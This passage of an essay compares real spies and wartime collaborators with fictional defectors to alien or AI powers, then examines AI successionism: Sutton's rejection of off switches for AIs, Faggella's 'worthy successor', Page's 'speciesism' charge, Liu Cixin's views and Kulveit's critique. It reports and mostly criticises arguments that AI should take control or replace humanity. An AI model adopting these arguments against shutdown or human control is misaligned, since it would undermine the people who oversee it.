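The numbers are so small that a few new cases could change the result. Herbig's previous report, *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), covered 173 people. According to The Washington Times (2008), 17 of the 37 who had spied since 1990 acted mainly from ideology or foreign allegiance, and 10 for money. Herbig told the newspaper that the 11 cases since 2000 were too few to show a trend. By 2017 she had 67 people who had spied since 1990, and money led ideology by one.

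These are also mostly the spies who failed. Of those who began in the 1980s, 39 per cent were stopped before they passed on any information. A skilled or lucky spy may never appear in a public database, and nobody knows whether such spies have the same motives as those who walked into an embassy the FBI was watching.

A list of spies' motives also doesn't explain why other people stay loyal. Taylor and Snow estimate that fewer than one in 100,000 people with access to secrets ever commit treason. Far more people than that have debts or hate their boss. A motive that is common among spies may be almost as common among their honest colleagues, so it predicts very little on its own.

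In Project Slammer, American intelligence agencies interviewed convicted spies and assessed them psychologically. The Intelligence Community Staff's *Project SLAMMER Interim Report* (1990) covers only men, most of whom had volunteered. The typical spy thought he was special, deserved better and had no easier way out of his situation. He didn't think he was a bad person or a traitor, and he saw spying as a victimless crime. He felt remorse only after his arrest, over his own stress and the pain he had caused his family.

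A prisoner has obvious reasons to say that he had no choice and meant no harm, so his account is poor evidence of what motivated him at the time. It is better evidence of how people live with what they have done. The interviewers also talked to people who knew the spies, which helps a little.

### Two physicists at Los Alamos

Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall resemble the ETO's scientists more than most of the people in Herbig's study do. Both worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos in New Mexico and approached the Soviet Union on their own initiative, and neither did it for the money. They are not in the study because they began spying before 1947.

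Fuchs, a German, joined the Communist Party in 1932 because he thought the other parties would not stand up to Hitler. He fled to Britain the next year. When he learned in 1941 that his new job was to help build an atomic bomb, he contacted Soviet intelligence through another party member. He later gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. In January 1950 he confessed to William Skardon, an interrogator from Britain's security service, MI5.

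In his confession, Fuchs said he had completely trusted Soviet policy and had believed that the Western Allies were deliberately letting Russia and Germany fight each other to the death. He had kept his spying separate from his friendships through what he called "controlled schizophrenia". By the late 1940s he disapproved of much that the Soviet government was doing, but he still expected it to build a new world, in which he would one day stand up and say what it was doing wrong.

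Hall was an American who went to Los Alamos at eighteen. In October 1944, while Hall was on leave in New York, he and his Harvard friend Saville Sax went looking for a Soviet contact. The FBI questioned both men in 1951 but never charged Hall, because the main evidence came from decoded Soviet messages that the government wanted to keep secret. In a statement published in 1997, Hall said he had worried about an American monopoly of the bomb, especially if a depression followed the war. He admitted he had been wrong about the nature of the Soviet state but still thought his younger self had been right on the main point.

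Both men gave accounts that suited them. Fuchs seems to have hoped to keep his post at a British nuclear laboratory, so he had a reason to say that doubts had already ended his old loyalty. Hall was writing after half a century in which no country had used the bomb again, so he could describe a reckless act as a contribution to the balance of power. But neither had to invent his politics to explain what he had done, because both had been on the left before they went to Los Alamos.

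### Occupied France and the Yangtze Delta

Convinced supporters of the occupier were rare in wartime France. Lemmes estimates that perhaps 250,000 people were collaborationists at some point in the war, out of a population of about 40 million. The historian Philippe Burrin, whose work Lemmes draws on, estimated that they had one or two million sympathisers, based on sales of collaborationist weekly papers. Sales are only a rough guide, because people buy papers for many reasons.

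Far more people helped Germany by doing business with it. At least 1,000 to 1,500 French companies worked on German construction projects, including the Atlantic Wall coastal defences. Lemmes notes that very few firms did this out of sympathy with Germany. Most were adapting, trying to survive or taking a chance to make money, and these motives often overlapped.

Burrin calls Stanley Hoffmann's two categories, state collaboration and collaborationism, branches of the same tree, since both aimed to work constructively with Germany.

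Believers were even scarcer among collaborators in China. Brook (2008), in *Collaboration in the History of Wartime East Asia*, looks at the Yangtze Delta, the densely populated region between Shanghai and Nanjing that Japan invaded in 1937. Collaboration there began in the county towns, rather than with the government as in France. Local notables came forward to work with an army that had just brutalised Chinese civilians. They mostly did practical work, such as finding food, organising transport and keeping order. Brook finds little evidence that more than a few of them took Japan's war aims seriously, and says that none imagined the arrangement would be permanent.

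Their public statements give a different impression. In January 1939 a Shanghai residents' association wrote to the city's collaborationist government about a local matter, praising Japan's fine culture and its "deep love of China". Brook warns against taking this praise as evidence that the writers believed it. They wanted something from the authorities and had to write this way to get it. The same caution applies to the Sect's praise of Colossus.

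### Elites and everyone else

The ETO is full of professors and officials, Baltar is a famous scientist, and the *AI 2027* committee has the power to shut down the world's most advanced AI. Real spies come from more varied backgrounds. Of the 85 people in Herbig's study who spied while serving in the military, only ten were officers. Many of those who began spying in the 1980s were young enlisted men with a high-school education who tried to sell secrets and failed.

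Recent spies seem to be better educated. Herbig could trace the schooling of 40 who began after 1990, and 14 of them had postgraduate degrees, though she has no information on another 27. Yet the same group includes a truck driver, a pizza parlour clerk and a taekwondo instructor. Of the 62 spies who had no security clearance when they began, 21 relied on an accomplice with access to the secrets.

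The elites who do appear in these records are there partly because they had access to something worth betraying. Fuchs and Hall could give away the bomb because they were helping to design it. A bus driver who shared their politics would have had nothing to offer. Ye Wenjie's access to a transmitter likewise explains her betrayal better than the ETO's theory about educated people does.

Occupiers also seek out elites. An army that wants food delivered needs people who already know the merchants and can give orders. Hitler preferred to work through established leaders with a public following and made less use of local fascists. The Cylons similarly keep an elected president in office on New Caprica.

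The French collaborationist groups started out largely middle and upper class, with few industrial or farm workers. In 1943 and 1944 many of the better-off members left, and young working-class men, often with unstable jobs or a criminal record, took their place. Liu's trilogy has the same order, with intellectuals coming first and a crowd following.

But Liu's crowd joins the Earth Security Force because the Trisolarans have won, whereas these Frenchmen joined when Germany was starting to lose. Lemmes says some who joined the Milice, Vichy's force against the resistance, wanted work or were avoiding compulsory labour in Germany.

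The Milice also struggled to recruit. It had about 25,000 members in 1943, fewer than its founders had expected, while the Earth Security Force turns applicants away. The French record shows that being weaker than an occupier is not enough to make most people want to serve it. But France, despite its hardship, was not a starving camp, so we can't tell from it how many people would apply under the conditions Liu describes.

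### Hating one's own side

Ye and Evans condemn the whole human race, themselves included, which none of the people in these studies does. The nearest category in Herbig's figures is disgruntlement, which usually means anger at an employer and was the main motive of 27 of her 209 spies.

Her ideological spies talk mostly about helping the other side. Walter Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst who spied for Cuba with his wife Gwendolyn for three decades without pay, denied that anti-Americanism had motivated them. He said "our objective was to help the Cuban people defend their revolution". Ana Montes, Cuba's most valuable agent in American military intelligence, said American policy towards Cuba was cruel and she felt morally obliged to help the island. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer who let an Israeli official photograph classified weapons documents, thought he could help Israel without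 harming the United States.

All three said this in court or to the press after their arrest, when hatred would have been the worst thing to admit. But their conduct partly supports what they said. The Myerses took no money for work that could have sent them to prison at any time, which suggests that their conviction was strong.

There was more hatred among collaborators in occupied France. The collaborationist parties wanted to purge the country of communists, freemasons and Jews, and they despised the republic that had governed France before the war. In the Yangtze Delta, most of the Chinese who did support Japan's claims wanted to get rid of Jiang Jieshi's Nationalist government.

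These people hated part of their own society and thought of themselves as its better part. An Adventist can't consistently do this, because he belongs to the species he wants destroyed. This makes the Adventists the least realistic defectors in the table, at least in how much they hate. A believable Adventist might blame other people for what humanity has become and quietly exempt himself.

Jammer fits the historical evidence much better. He works for the Cylons partly because the resistance's attacks endanger the people he cares about. Brook raises the same problem with the case of a mine that killed two dozen Japanese soldiers and provoked a massacre of hundreds of villagers. He insists on counting the villagers' deaths among the consequences of resistance, though he doesn't conclude that resistance was wrong.

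### One motive or several

Herbig's coders identified only one motive for 100 of her 209 spies. The share fell from 44 of 68 in the first period to 22 of 67 in the last. It seems more likely that journalists and courts published more about the recent cases, which would have given the coders more motives to find, than that people's motives became more complicated.

Even a single motive may have another behind it. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to the Soviet Union, first did so for $50,000 to pay his debts. He later explained that the money mattered because it showed that "Rick Ames was not a failure". *Treason 101*, a guide to insider threats, similarly suggests that apparent greed can come from emotional needs, since money also stands for success and power.

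The psychiatrist David Charney interviewed three American spies who had wanted money and concluded that the underlying motive was usually fear of failure. The sample is small, and a psychiatrist is likely to find a psychological cause. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, also traces the first published version of the MICE scheme to a 1988 memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States. The scheme's four motives began as an experienced officer's summary, and researchers have had to add others, such as ingratiation.

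The stories match the real cases fairly well in giving their traitors mixed motives. Case wants his nerves back and fears losing them, then keeps going out of curiosity. Ye is driven by her philosophy, her father's death and years of loneliness. Pan Han joins the Adventists for ideological reasons and finds that his position brings him fame. He resembles the French collaborationists, who according to Lemmes also pursued personal and political ambitions.

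Greer is simpler by the time he runs Decima, because nearly everything he does follows from one belief. Nine real spies in the latest period Herbig studied acted from divided loyalties alone, so having a single motive, as Greer does, is unusual but not absurd.

The stories rarely include love, even though ingratiation was the main motive of 19 of her spies. In one recent case, Benjamin Bishop, a 59-year-old retired army officer, gave classified information to a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student with whom he was having an affair. The nearest fictional equivalent is Baltar, with his Cylon lover.

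### The moment of joining

Ye's decision to reply at sunrise is the best-known in any of these stories, and some real spies made a similar decision to volunteer. Hall went to New York and found a Soviet contact. Fuchs decided to pass information to the Soviets when he learned what he was working on. More than half of the spies in each of the periods Herbig studied volunteered, many by calling or walking into a foreign embassy.

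But people usually volunteer only after a gradual process. The spies in Project Slammer said their options kept narrowing until espionage seemed reasonable. They often worked out how to spy while they were deciding to do it, and each encouraged the other. Later, some found the work stressful or thought about confessing, but they didn't know how to do so without being heavily punished. In *Turning a blind eye to spies* (1994), part of another Slammer report printed in Harper's, spies discuss clues that colleagues could have noticed, and there would be few such clues if people became spies all at once.

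James Fondren's case was even more gradual. Fondren, a retired American air force officer, was struggling to start a consulting business when Tai-Shen Kuo, a friend from his country club, offered him a client. Kuo was working for Chinese intelligence. Fondren wrote opinion papers for $800 to $1,500 each, and kept writing them after he returned to government work in 2001 and regained access to secrets. Some of the later papers contained classified information. He could tell himself that he was doing much the same work as before. Claire Mahoney is drawn in gradually too, though faster, solving puzzles for Samaritan before she knows it exists.

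The Slammer interviewers concluded that people almost always think of spying only after they have reached a position of trust. But a Cuban official recruited Kendall Myers and his wife first, and then told him to look for a government job with access to secrets. The interviewers' conclusion probably reflects the volunteers they spoke to, and an ideological organisation such as the ETO might well recruit people first and then send them to find positions of trust, as the Cubans did.

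In France, the occupation turned many people into collaborationists. According to Lemmes, only a minority of party members had been politically active before the war. Those who stayed after November 1942, when Germany occupied the rest of the country, became more radical as their neighbours turned against them. For the same reason, it is plausible that Jammer changes gradually and that a recruit stays in the Earth Security Force for the bombing.

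A story can still have a decisive moment without being false, since some choices rule out later ones. Ye could not recall her message, but a spy who has passed one document can decide not to pass another. Of the spies who began between 1947 and 1979, 37 per cent continued for five years or more, which required them to decide repeatedly to go on.

### Misjudging the power one serves

Vichy's leaders hoped that Germany would accept France as a junior partner in the new Europe. Lemmes explains that Hitler never intended to do so, but encouraged the hope because it made Vichy's leaders eager to anticipate German demands. The collaborationists in Paris misjudged their own importance. The German ambassador, Otto Abetz, helped organise them partly to put pressure on Vichy and keep the French divided. They also depended on German money to publish their papers.

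Ye and the Redemptionists expect the Trisolarans to share their hopes, and Hall and Fuchs made the same kind of mistake about the Soviet Union. Believers often make this mistake about a powerful stranger, and distance makes it easier. Fuchs trusted Soviet policy but had never lived in the Soviet Union.

People who collaborated for practical reasons had less to be wrong about. The notables of the Yangtze Delta treated Japanese rule as something to wait out, and it ended in 1945. The occupiers had more illusions. According to a library's summary of Brook's *Collaboration*, working with local elites caused tensions that undermined Japan's chances of keeping the area. The stronger side makes this kind of error in only a few of the stories. One example is Colossus, whose own worshippers help bring it down.

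Some real spies didn't know which power they were helping. Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, gave secrets about Taiwan's defences to Tai Shen Kuo because he thought they would go to Taiwan, but Kuo sent them to China. Brian Orr, a computer engineer who had worked for the air force, tried to sell material on military satellites to a Chinese representative who was actually an FBI agent. In Neuromancer, the AI Wintermute uses a similar deception when it hires its crew through Armitage, a false persona it created, though a nonhuman power might have less need for such tricks.

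Real spymasters do tend to treat a spy well while he is useful, flattering and reassuring him because a frightened agent may stop spying. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, still felt neglected. In March 2000 he complained in a letter to his handlers that he had nearly sacrificed himself for them and got "silence" in return. His position resembles that of the ETO's members, who wait four years for a message that never comes.

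Jammer bets that humans in uniform can soften the occupation. Vichy officials made the same claim. One of them, Maurice Papon, stood trial decades later for his part in deporting Jews. Palgrave's *The Banality of Judgment* describes a test of this defence that doesn't rely on the collaborators' accounts. The test found that more Jews survived in countries where senior officials stayed in office and worked with the Germans.

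The finding gives the argument some support, but it doesn't excuse Papon. The Germans may have left officials in place where they already planned a lighter occupation, and a government can save lives overall while one of its officials helps deport people. The same objection applies to Jammer, who arrests prisoners himself.

### Going over to other humans

Every real defector in this evidence joined other people and could expect to live among them, whereas a defector to Trisolaris has nowhere comparable to go. After his release from prison in 1959, Fuchs moved to East Germany, where he married and had a successful career in nuclear research. Marta Velazquez, who recruited Ana Montes for Cuba, left for Sweden when Montes began cooperating with the American authorities, and was still living there when Herbig wrote.

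The difference affects motives too, because divided loyalties usually depend on relatives, a language, a religion or a political movement that exists in more than one country. Of the 65 people Herbig counts as having this motive to some degree, 34 were naturalised American citizens. Humans have no relatives on Trisolaris. A person could become attached to machines after years of talking to them, but the spy files contain no comparable case.

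Human conquerors also need the people they conquer. In 1943 France supplied 40 per cent of the war material that occupied countries produced on German orders, which gave French officials and businessmen some bargaining power, although they gained little from it. The Trisolarans plan to keep only a small part of humanity, and the AI in *AI 2027* eventually does without humans altogether. A collaborator who based his expectations on European history would overestimate how long he would remain useful to such a power.

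Money may also matter less to someone who betrays humanity than it does to the spies in Herbig's figures. Ames could use his payments to clear his debts and live comfortably in the country he was betraying. If a nonhuman power is going to destroy every place where money is worth anything, it has to offer the traitor something else, most likely his life or his children's lives.

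## Technologists who want AI to succeed humanity, compared with the fictional defectors

Some technologists would accept AI replacing humanity without asking for anything in return, not even to be spared. Their view, AI successionism, combines the claim that AIs should eventually make the important decisions instead of humans with the claim that the future could be as good or better without humans. The two are easy to confuse, but Greer in *Person of Interest* holds only the first, since he wants Samaritan to govern people rather than replace them.

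### What they say

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is one of the most eminent people to argue along these lines. He helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, and in 2025 he received the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science. David A. Price interviewed him for a Wall Street Journal essay, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts. Sutton told Price that AIs are like children, and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Price asked whether he would be at peace if AIs decided to wipe out humanity. "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA," Sutton answered. He said that most species eventually go extinct, and that if humans were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK."

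The analogy between AIs and children leaves out most of what makes it safe to give children independence. Children grow up subject to police and courts, and they never become strong enough to kill everybody. Sutton is right that it would be monstrous to attach an off switch to a person, but he also has to show that an AI is a person in the relevant sense.

In a 2025 podcast interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, he argued that succession to AI, or to humans enhanced with it, is inevitable. His argument has four steps:

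1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The first step is true, but countries can cooperate without a world government, as they did to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The last step is doubtful among humans, since the cleverest people are rarely in charge, though it looks stronger if the gap in intelligence between AI and people is as large as the one between people and chimpanzees. Even if all four steps hold, they show only that succession will happen.

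Sutton also argues that AI succession could be good. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that in a 2023 public debate, Sutton said it may be desirable, and even necessary, to give advanced AIs autonomy one day. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he wants "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. Such cooperation depends on each side having something the other wants, though, and Sutton expects the AIs to end up with the resources.

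Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, cares more about what kind of AI takes over. On his podcast, *The Trajectory*, he asks how people should "define and create a worthy successor", meaning an AI so impressive that humans would want it to replace them. In 2025, as Wired first reported, he held a symposium on the "posthuman transition" in a $30 million mansion in San Francisco. In a LinkedIn post quoted in Tangermann's *Perchance to Dream*, he wrote that his guests included founders of AI companies valued at up to $5 billion. He complained that people at the big laboratories know that AGI, meaning AI at least as capable as people, "is likely to end humanity" but don't talk about it.

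Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes another symposium he held that September at the New York Academy of Sciences. Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, a flame that humanity carries like a torch. He asked, if AI could carry it much further and have better experiences than any human has had, shouldn't we let it?

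Faggella's torch image works against his case for replacing humanity, because lighting a second torch doesn't put out the first. Someone could accept everything he says about consciousness and still want AIs to spread through the galaxy while humans keep the Earth. To argue for replacement, he needs a further premise, for example that humans would use up resources that the AIs could use better.

The best-known argument on this subject took place at a private party in 2015, when Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for putting humans ahead of digital minds. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote in his book *Life 3.0* that Page made a "passionate" case for digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and thought it would be wrong to restrain it. Garrison Lovely's *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk* repeats a report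 that Page considered Musk's worry "sentimental nonsense". These accounts come from people other than Page, and Musk has told the story partly to explain why he helped start OpenAI as a rival to Google. Page probably did say something like this, but an argument at a party is poor evidence of exactly what he believed then, and even weaker evidence of what he believes now.

### How common the view is

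Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who works at Microsoft, told Price that such ideas are staples of conversation when AI researchers meet at dinners and parties. He described a feeling among them that anyone who favours people over AI has caught a "reprehensible mind virus". Lanier thinks the believers are few but "positioned in stations of great influence". This is his impression from conversations he has heard, and people say things at parties that they would never act on.

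Price calls the view niche, while Vox says it is not fringe and is becoming highly influential. Both could be right if a few powerful people hold it. Vox's evidence for the view's influence is mixed. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the New York symposium, as did people from think tanks that shape American AI policy. But Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, also attended and said he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella replied that Carson was "in probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you."

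Vox also points to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement founded in 2022 by the physicist Guillaume Verdon. He calls it a "meta-religion" and has written that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The investor Marc Andreessen named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints" in a manifesto. But he also wrote there that people "will always be the masters of technology", a lineJan Kulveit quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* and one that is close to the opposite of successionism. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once told Verdon online, "you cannot outaccelerate me". This sounds like a joke about speed and isn't evidence of whether he wants humanity to survive. Many people who want to build AI quickly expect humans to enjoy the results.

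Headlines have made the group look larger and more sinister than the interviews do. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* retells Price's essay, but Sutton isn't secretive, and calling extinction acceptable under one condition is different from hoping for it.

Successionists may matter even if they are few. In a 2026 interview summarised by Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun argued that so few people can build the most advanced AI that their personal beliefs may affect everyone. She was troubled that prominent voices disagree about whether humans should stay in control, because this makes safety policy harder to advance. A successionist can have this effect just by making the question look open, without persuading the public.

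### Liu Cixin's fondness for AI

Liu Cixin, who invented the Earth-Trisolaris Organization, also thinks that humans may not inherit the future. In an interview with the People's Daily, reported by Global Times in October 2026, he said that AI "points to the future of Earth's civilization" and that this future "may not belong to humans, but it is still meaningful". His main reason is people's physical limits. Evolution prepared them to survive on Earth, and he thinks that with their present abilities they will never spread through the universe, but that AI might.

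An Italian version of the interview, Chen's *Intelligenza Artificiale ed esplorazione spaziale*, adds that Liu feels a strong affection for AI and considers his attitude unconventional, since most people ask whether AI will conquer or replace humanity. At a Chinese science fiction conference in March 2026, he had compared humanity to the small program that starts a computer, according to Kenh14's *Lưu Từ Hân cảnh báo tương lai nền văn minh Trái Đất*, a Vietnamese news report. The program loads the operating system and then withdraws because its job is done, not because a virus has destroyed it. Musk made almost the same comparison in 2014, but hoped it was untrue.

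Liu's comparison makes the handover look painless by leaving out people, the only ones who could suffer from it. A start-up program has no interests and loses nothing when it stops running, but most people want to go on living. According to Kenh14, Liu also distinguishes the human species from its civilization, a body of information that could move to a new carrier. He seems to imagine a gradual inheritance, which would be much less objectionable than a massacre if people really had a choice.

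He is also more cautious than that comparison suggests. He told the People's Daily that the usual picture of AI suddenly overtaking humans may be too simple, and that humans still have options. He expects them to merge with machines through brain implants and similar technology: "If we cannot beat it, we can join it." If AI races ahead while humans stay as they are, he said, AI becomes the alien, and survival becomes the first question. He still wants humans to travel to Mars and the moons of Jupiter, because he thinks sending probes is not enough.

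The ETO's programme is not Liu's own. He said in the interview that the novel's darker themes began as devices to hold readers' attention, and that he might hesitate before using some of them again. He sometimes feels that he has lit a fire he can no longer control. Ye Wenjie says almost the same thing to her interrogator about the ETO, which she founded.

### Would they fit into the ETO?

The ETO's founders start from a grievance against people, but nobody at Faggella's symposium seems to have a comparable one. Sutton calls humans currently the most interesting part of the universe, and Faggella and Liu care most about what intelligence could become.

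Admiration for a superior being can still turn into contempt for those who fall short of it. Kulveit quotes a post in which Faggella says that "dumb apes forever" would be a bad ending for life on Earth, and another in which he imagines minds as far above humans as humans are above rodents. Price detects a distaste for the human body among successionists, who he says see it as slow and fragile. An Adventist would think these criticisms far too mild. He hates people for being cruel, whereas Faggella looks down on them for being limited, and cruelty seems to deserve punishment in a way that limitation doesn't.

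Page's charge of speciesism resembles Evans's creed that all lives are equal, but Evans wanted to protect swallows, while Page wanted to stop humans from holding back minds that might surpass theirs. Equality alone doesn't justify replacing humans in either case. A successionist also has to argue that AIs would have better or more valuable lives, and that this would make up for the loss of human lives.

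Unlike the ETO, which hides its aims, successionists discuss theirs openly on podcasts. Sutton told a large conference in Shanghai in September 2025 that certain organisations and people exaggerate the danger of AI because they benefit from the fear (Shanghai Municipal Government, *AI fear exaggerated*, 2025). Faggella let a journalist into the New York symposium and invited people who disagreed with him. Such openness is unusual for a fifth column, and it gives opponents a chance to answer.

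But the openness has limits, and Vox's reporter had to agree to name only the keynote speakers when quoting people, because the others knew that their view is taboo. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told her that if humans didn't survive at all, "on the cosmic level, I'm okay with it." He said that AIs have learned from human writing, so in a sense the human spirit would live on.

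His colleagues may never have heard him say this. He matters more here than Sutton does, because everybody can take Sutton's known opinions into account when Sutton gives advice. He could sit unnoticed on a committee like the one in *AI 2027*. He may have kept quiet for the ordinary reason that he didn't want strangers shouting at him. Vox doesn't report that he has sabotaged anything or ignored a safety rule. He could do exactly the same work as a colleague who fears extinction, until they face a decision on which their views lead to different choices.

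The successionists also differ from the ETO in wanting to build the nonhuman power. The Trisolarans exist whether or not Ye replies, and their aims were fixed long before she heard of them. People who train an AI can examine it, change it, or decide not to make it, so they have a much better chance than Ye of getting something they approve of. They are also more responsible for the outcome, because they can't say the machine had its own plans from the start. On this point they are much closer to de Garis's Cosmists than to anyone in Liu's novel.

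Individual AI builders can say that somebody else would do the work anyway. Several companies are working on AI, so one researcher's resignation would probably make little difference. Ye doesn't have this excuse, because she alone could give away Earth's position at that moment. But every builder can use the excuse at once, and it is weak coming from a successionist who encourages others to join in.

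The ETO has hopes for the invasion but sets no conditions on it. Ye asks the Trisolarans to reform humanity but cannot make them do it. Page, as Tegmark reports him, seems to have set no conditions either, since he thought it enough to leave digital minds unrestrained and let the best ones win. Sutton's condition is that humans must really be holding the universe back. Faggella requires a "worthy" successor, which rules out a great many machines. An AI that killed everyone and felt nothing would put out the flame he cares about, so he has as much reason as anybody to prevent it.

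It is unclear who would check whether an AI met this condition, or how. There is no accepted test for machine consciousness, and a machine that had learned from human writing could describe an inner life whether or not it had one. People would also have to check while they could still refuse to hand over power. Greer asks Samaritan for its commands after he has already given it power, when a test of its worthiness would be useless. Sutton's objection to an off switch makes this worse, because if nobody could enforce the condition, people could only hope, like Ye, that the power they had chosen would meet it.

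Few of these people fit well into the ETO's three factions. The Adventists want humanity destroyed for its own sake, and none of the successionists mentioned here does. The researcher on the balcony comes closest, but he is only indifferent. The Redemptionists are a better match because they love a higher civilization for itself, and they would recognize Verdon's talk of a religion and of "having faith" in the universe's drive towards intelligence. But they expect humans to live alongside their Lord, and they don't consider human extinction an acceptable result.

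The Survivors, who hope that the Trisolarans will spare their descendants, partly resemble people who expect to merge with AI. A biologist at the same gathering wanted AI to design the merger and then take control of its own evolution, and he said that only a select group of people would make it through. Vox's reporter suspected that the group would be the sort of people who attend cocktail parties with the biologist. Liu's "we can join it" is less exclusive, because he doesn't say that anyone must be left behind.

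### Whether it is betrayal

One reader of Slashdot's extracts called the successionists "traitors to their own species". Another answered that the accusation is tribal and rests on fallacies such as an appeal to tradition. In *Neuromancer*, the agent Michèle hints at the same accusation when she tells Case that he has no care for his species.

A traitor has to owe loyalty to somebody, and successionists mostly deny that belonging to a species creates a duty of loyalty that outranks everything else. Faggella asks why people should tie their moral hopes forever to "23 chromosomes". The philosopher Derek Shiller similarly argued in a 2017 paper, *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, that if people could create artificial beings with much better lives, they would have strong reason to make room for them. Some defenders add that they feel no closer to the humans of ten thousand years from now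 than to whatever AIs might exist by then, because both would be strangers with unfamiliar values.

That last argument works only if succession is very slow. If AI displaces humanity within decades, as many successionists think possible, it will displace children who are already alive, and most parents feel closer to their own children than to a hypothetical machine.

Critics have two separate replies. The first accepts that loyalty matters. Vox's reporter argues that value is always value *to* someone, and that humans are valuable to humans, so they don't need to justify their existence from a cosmic vantage point. On this view, people may defend themselves without proving that they are the best possible minds, just as a family may keep its house even if another family deserves it more. But others can claim the same right. If an AI decided that AIs are valuable to AIs, the argument would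 leave the outcome to whoever is stronger.

The second reply is about consent and doesn't need any special loyalty to humans. Kulveit argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring about succession are force and trickery, and neither makes it right. He says people alive today have no moral right to make "extinction-level decisions" for everyone who might come later. Earlier generations struggled and sacrificed to get humanity this far, and he writes that going extinct "betrays that entire chain of sacrifice and hope."

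The appeal to ancestors is the weakest part of this argument. Our ancestors also hoped that we would keep their religions and obey their kings, and few people think we betray them by doing otherwise. The point about consent is much harder to answer, because successionists say they care about conscious beings, and the conscious beings who would lose most have not agreed. One could object that nobody asks future people about anything, and that a decision never to build successors would also decide their future for them. But if one generation holds back, the next can still choose differently, which it could not do if humanity had been replaced.

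A successionist can reply that waiting is dangerous too. If humans are likely to destroy themselves with some other weapon, holding back may leave the Earth with no intelligent life, whereas a powerful AI might at least preserve itself. This argument rests on several guesses, including that the AI would be conscious and that building it wouldn't add more danger than it removed, but it is still a serious one for anyone who thinks humanity's other prospects are very poor.

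Kulveit allows that a wiser humanity might one day choose to hand over to something else. He accuses successionists of defending this modest possibility when challenged, then treating it as support for whatever succession is likely to happen if nobody prevents it. He is probably right about some of them. A voluntary handover after long reflection would be hard to call a betrayal, but it is very different from a company releasing a machine it can't control.

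### Kulveit's explanation of why the idea spreads

Kulveit mainly asks why people find successionism attractive, whether or not it is true. He starts with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. Most people who work on making AI more capable know the argument that it could escape human control, and they also want to think of themselves as good. Others feel sad that machines may make their talents pointless, find extinction too dreadful to think about, or fear being on the wrong side of history. People have also learned from the past few centuries that technology usually makes life better, which conflicts with the arguments about AI risk.

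An idea that relieves the discomfort will tend to spread. It would work best if it told people that by building AI they are heroes, that history is on their side, and that the future will be good. Kulveit thinks people will put such an idea together from attitudes and ideas that are already popular, such as disgust at human cruelty, the campaign against speciesism, belief in inevitable progress, and the notion that AIs are our children. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines "mind children" in the 1980s. Kulveit adds that chatbots may spread milder versions themselves, since some win people's attention and protection by claiming to be conscious. But companies train their chatbots to appear harmless, and he isn't sure of the overall effect.

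The ETO has a different theory about itself, that science and philosophy weaken people's attachment to their own species. In Kulveit's account, someone could still love humanity, feel terrible about what they might be doing to it, and adopt successionism because it relieves that feeling. The convicted spies in Project Slammer eased their guilt in a similar way, by telling themselves that spying had no victims.

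The researcher who took comfort in the survival of human text fits this account well. De Garis doesn't, since he went on working without talking himself out of his fears. Other successionists may never have been uncomfortable. Someone who has always assumed that technology turns out well has no dread to relieve, and some defenders of the view don't work in AI, so they don't feel guilty about building it.

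A more basic objection is that this kind of explanation can discredit almost any belief. One could say that people worry about AI because they enjoy feeling they know a terrible secret. Sutton said something close to that in Shanghai when he claimed that certain people benefit from the fear. Neither explanation shows that the belief is false, and people can reach a comforting conclusion by sound reasoning.

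Kulveit has answered that ethics is so difficult that a clever person can build an impressive argument for nearly anything. He says that hardly any philosophers endorse the popular forms of successionism, so these views probably don't spread because of the quality of their arguments. The claim about philosophers is his impression, and Shiller is at least a partial exception. Kulveit's explanation also implies that successionism should be most common among the people closest to building advanced AI, which a survey could check. Lanier's dinners and Faggella's guest lists fit this pattern, but they would do so even if Kulveit were wrong, because those are the people who get invited.

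## How people in technology have read and used these stories

Kulveit attributes successionism to the feelings of people who build AI, while other critics blame the novels those people read. These critics usually make three claims: people in technology read such stories, they use them to describe themselves and their rivals, and the stories changed what they believe or do.

There is strong evidence that people in technology have read these stories, because many of them have said so in public. The evidence that they borrowed names and phrases from the stories is nearly as strong, although few of the borrowings have anything to do with betraying humanity. The evidence that a story changed someone's mind is much weaker, and a good deal of it comes from successful people's recollections of their youth.

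### Chinese founders in the dark forest

Some of the best-known Chinese admirers of Liu Cixin's trilogy run technology companies. Wei (2015), a media commentator writing days after *The Three-Body Problem* won the Hugo Award, listed five: Zhou Hongyi of the security company 360, Liu Chuanzhi of Lenovo, Lei Jun of Xiaomi, Robin Li of Baidu and Pony Ma of Tencent. When a journalist asked Ma at a forum what he was reading, he named the trilogy and a few of Liu's recent short stories. Zhou got a small part as an expert in a military think tank in a planned film of the novel.

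Wei adds that they all love the book "at least on the surface". A founder risks nothing by praising a fashionable novel, and Wei says these men had helped to make it fashionable.

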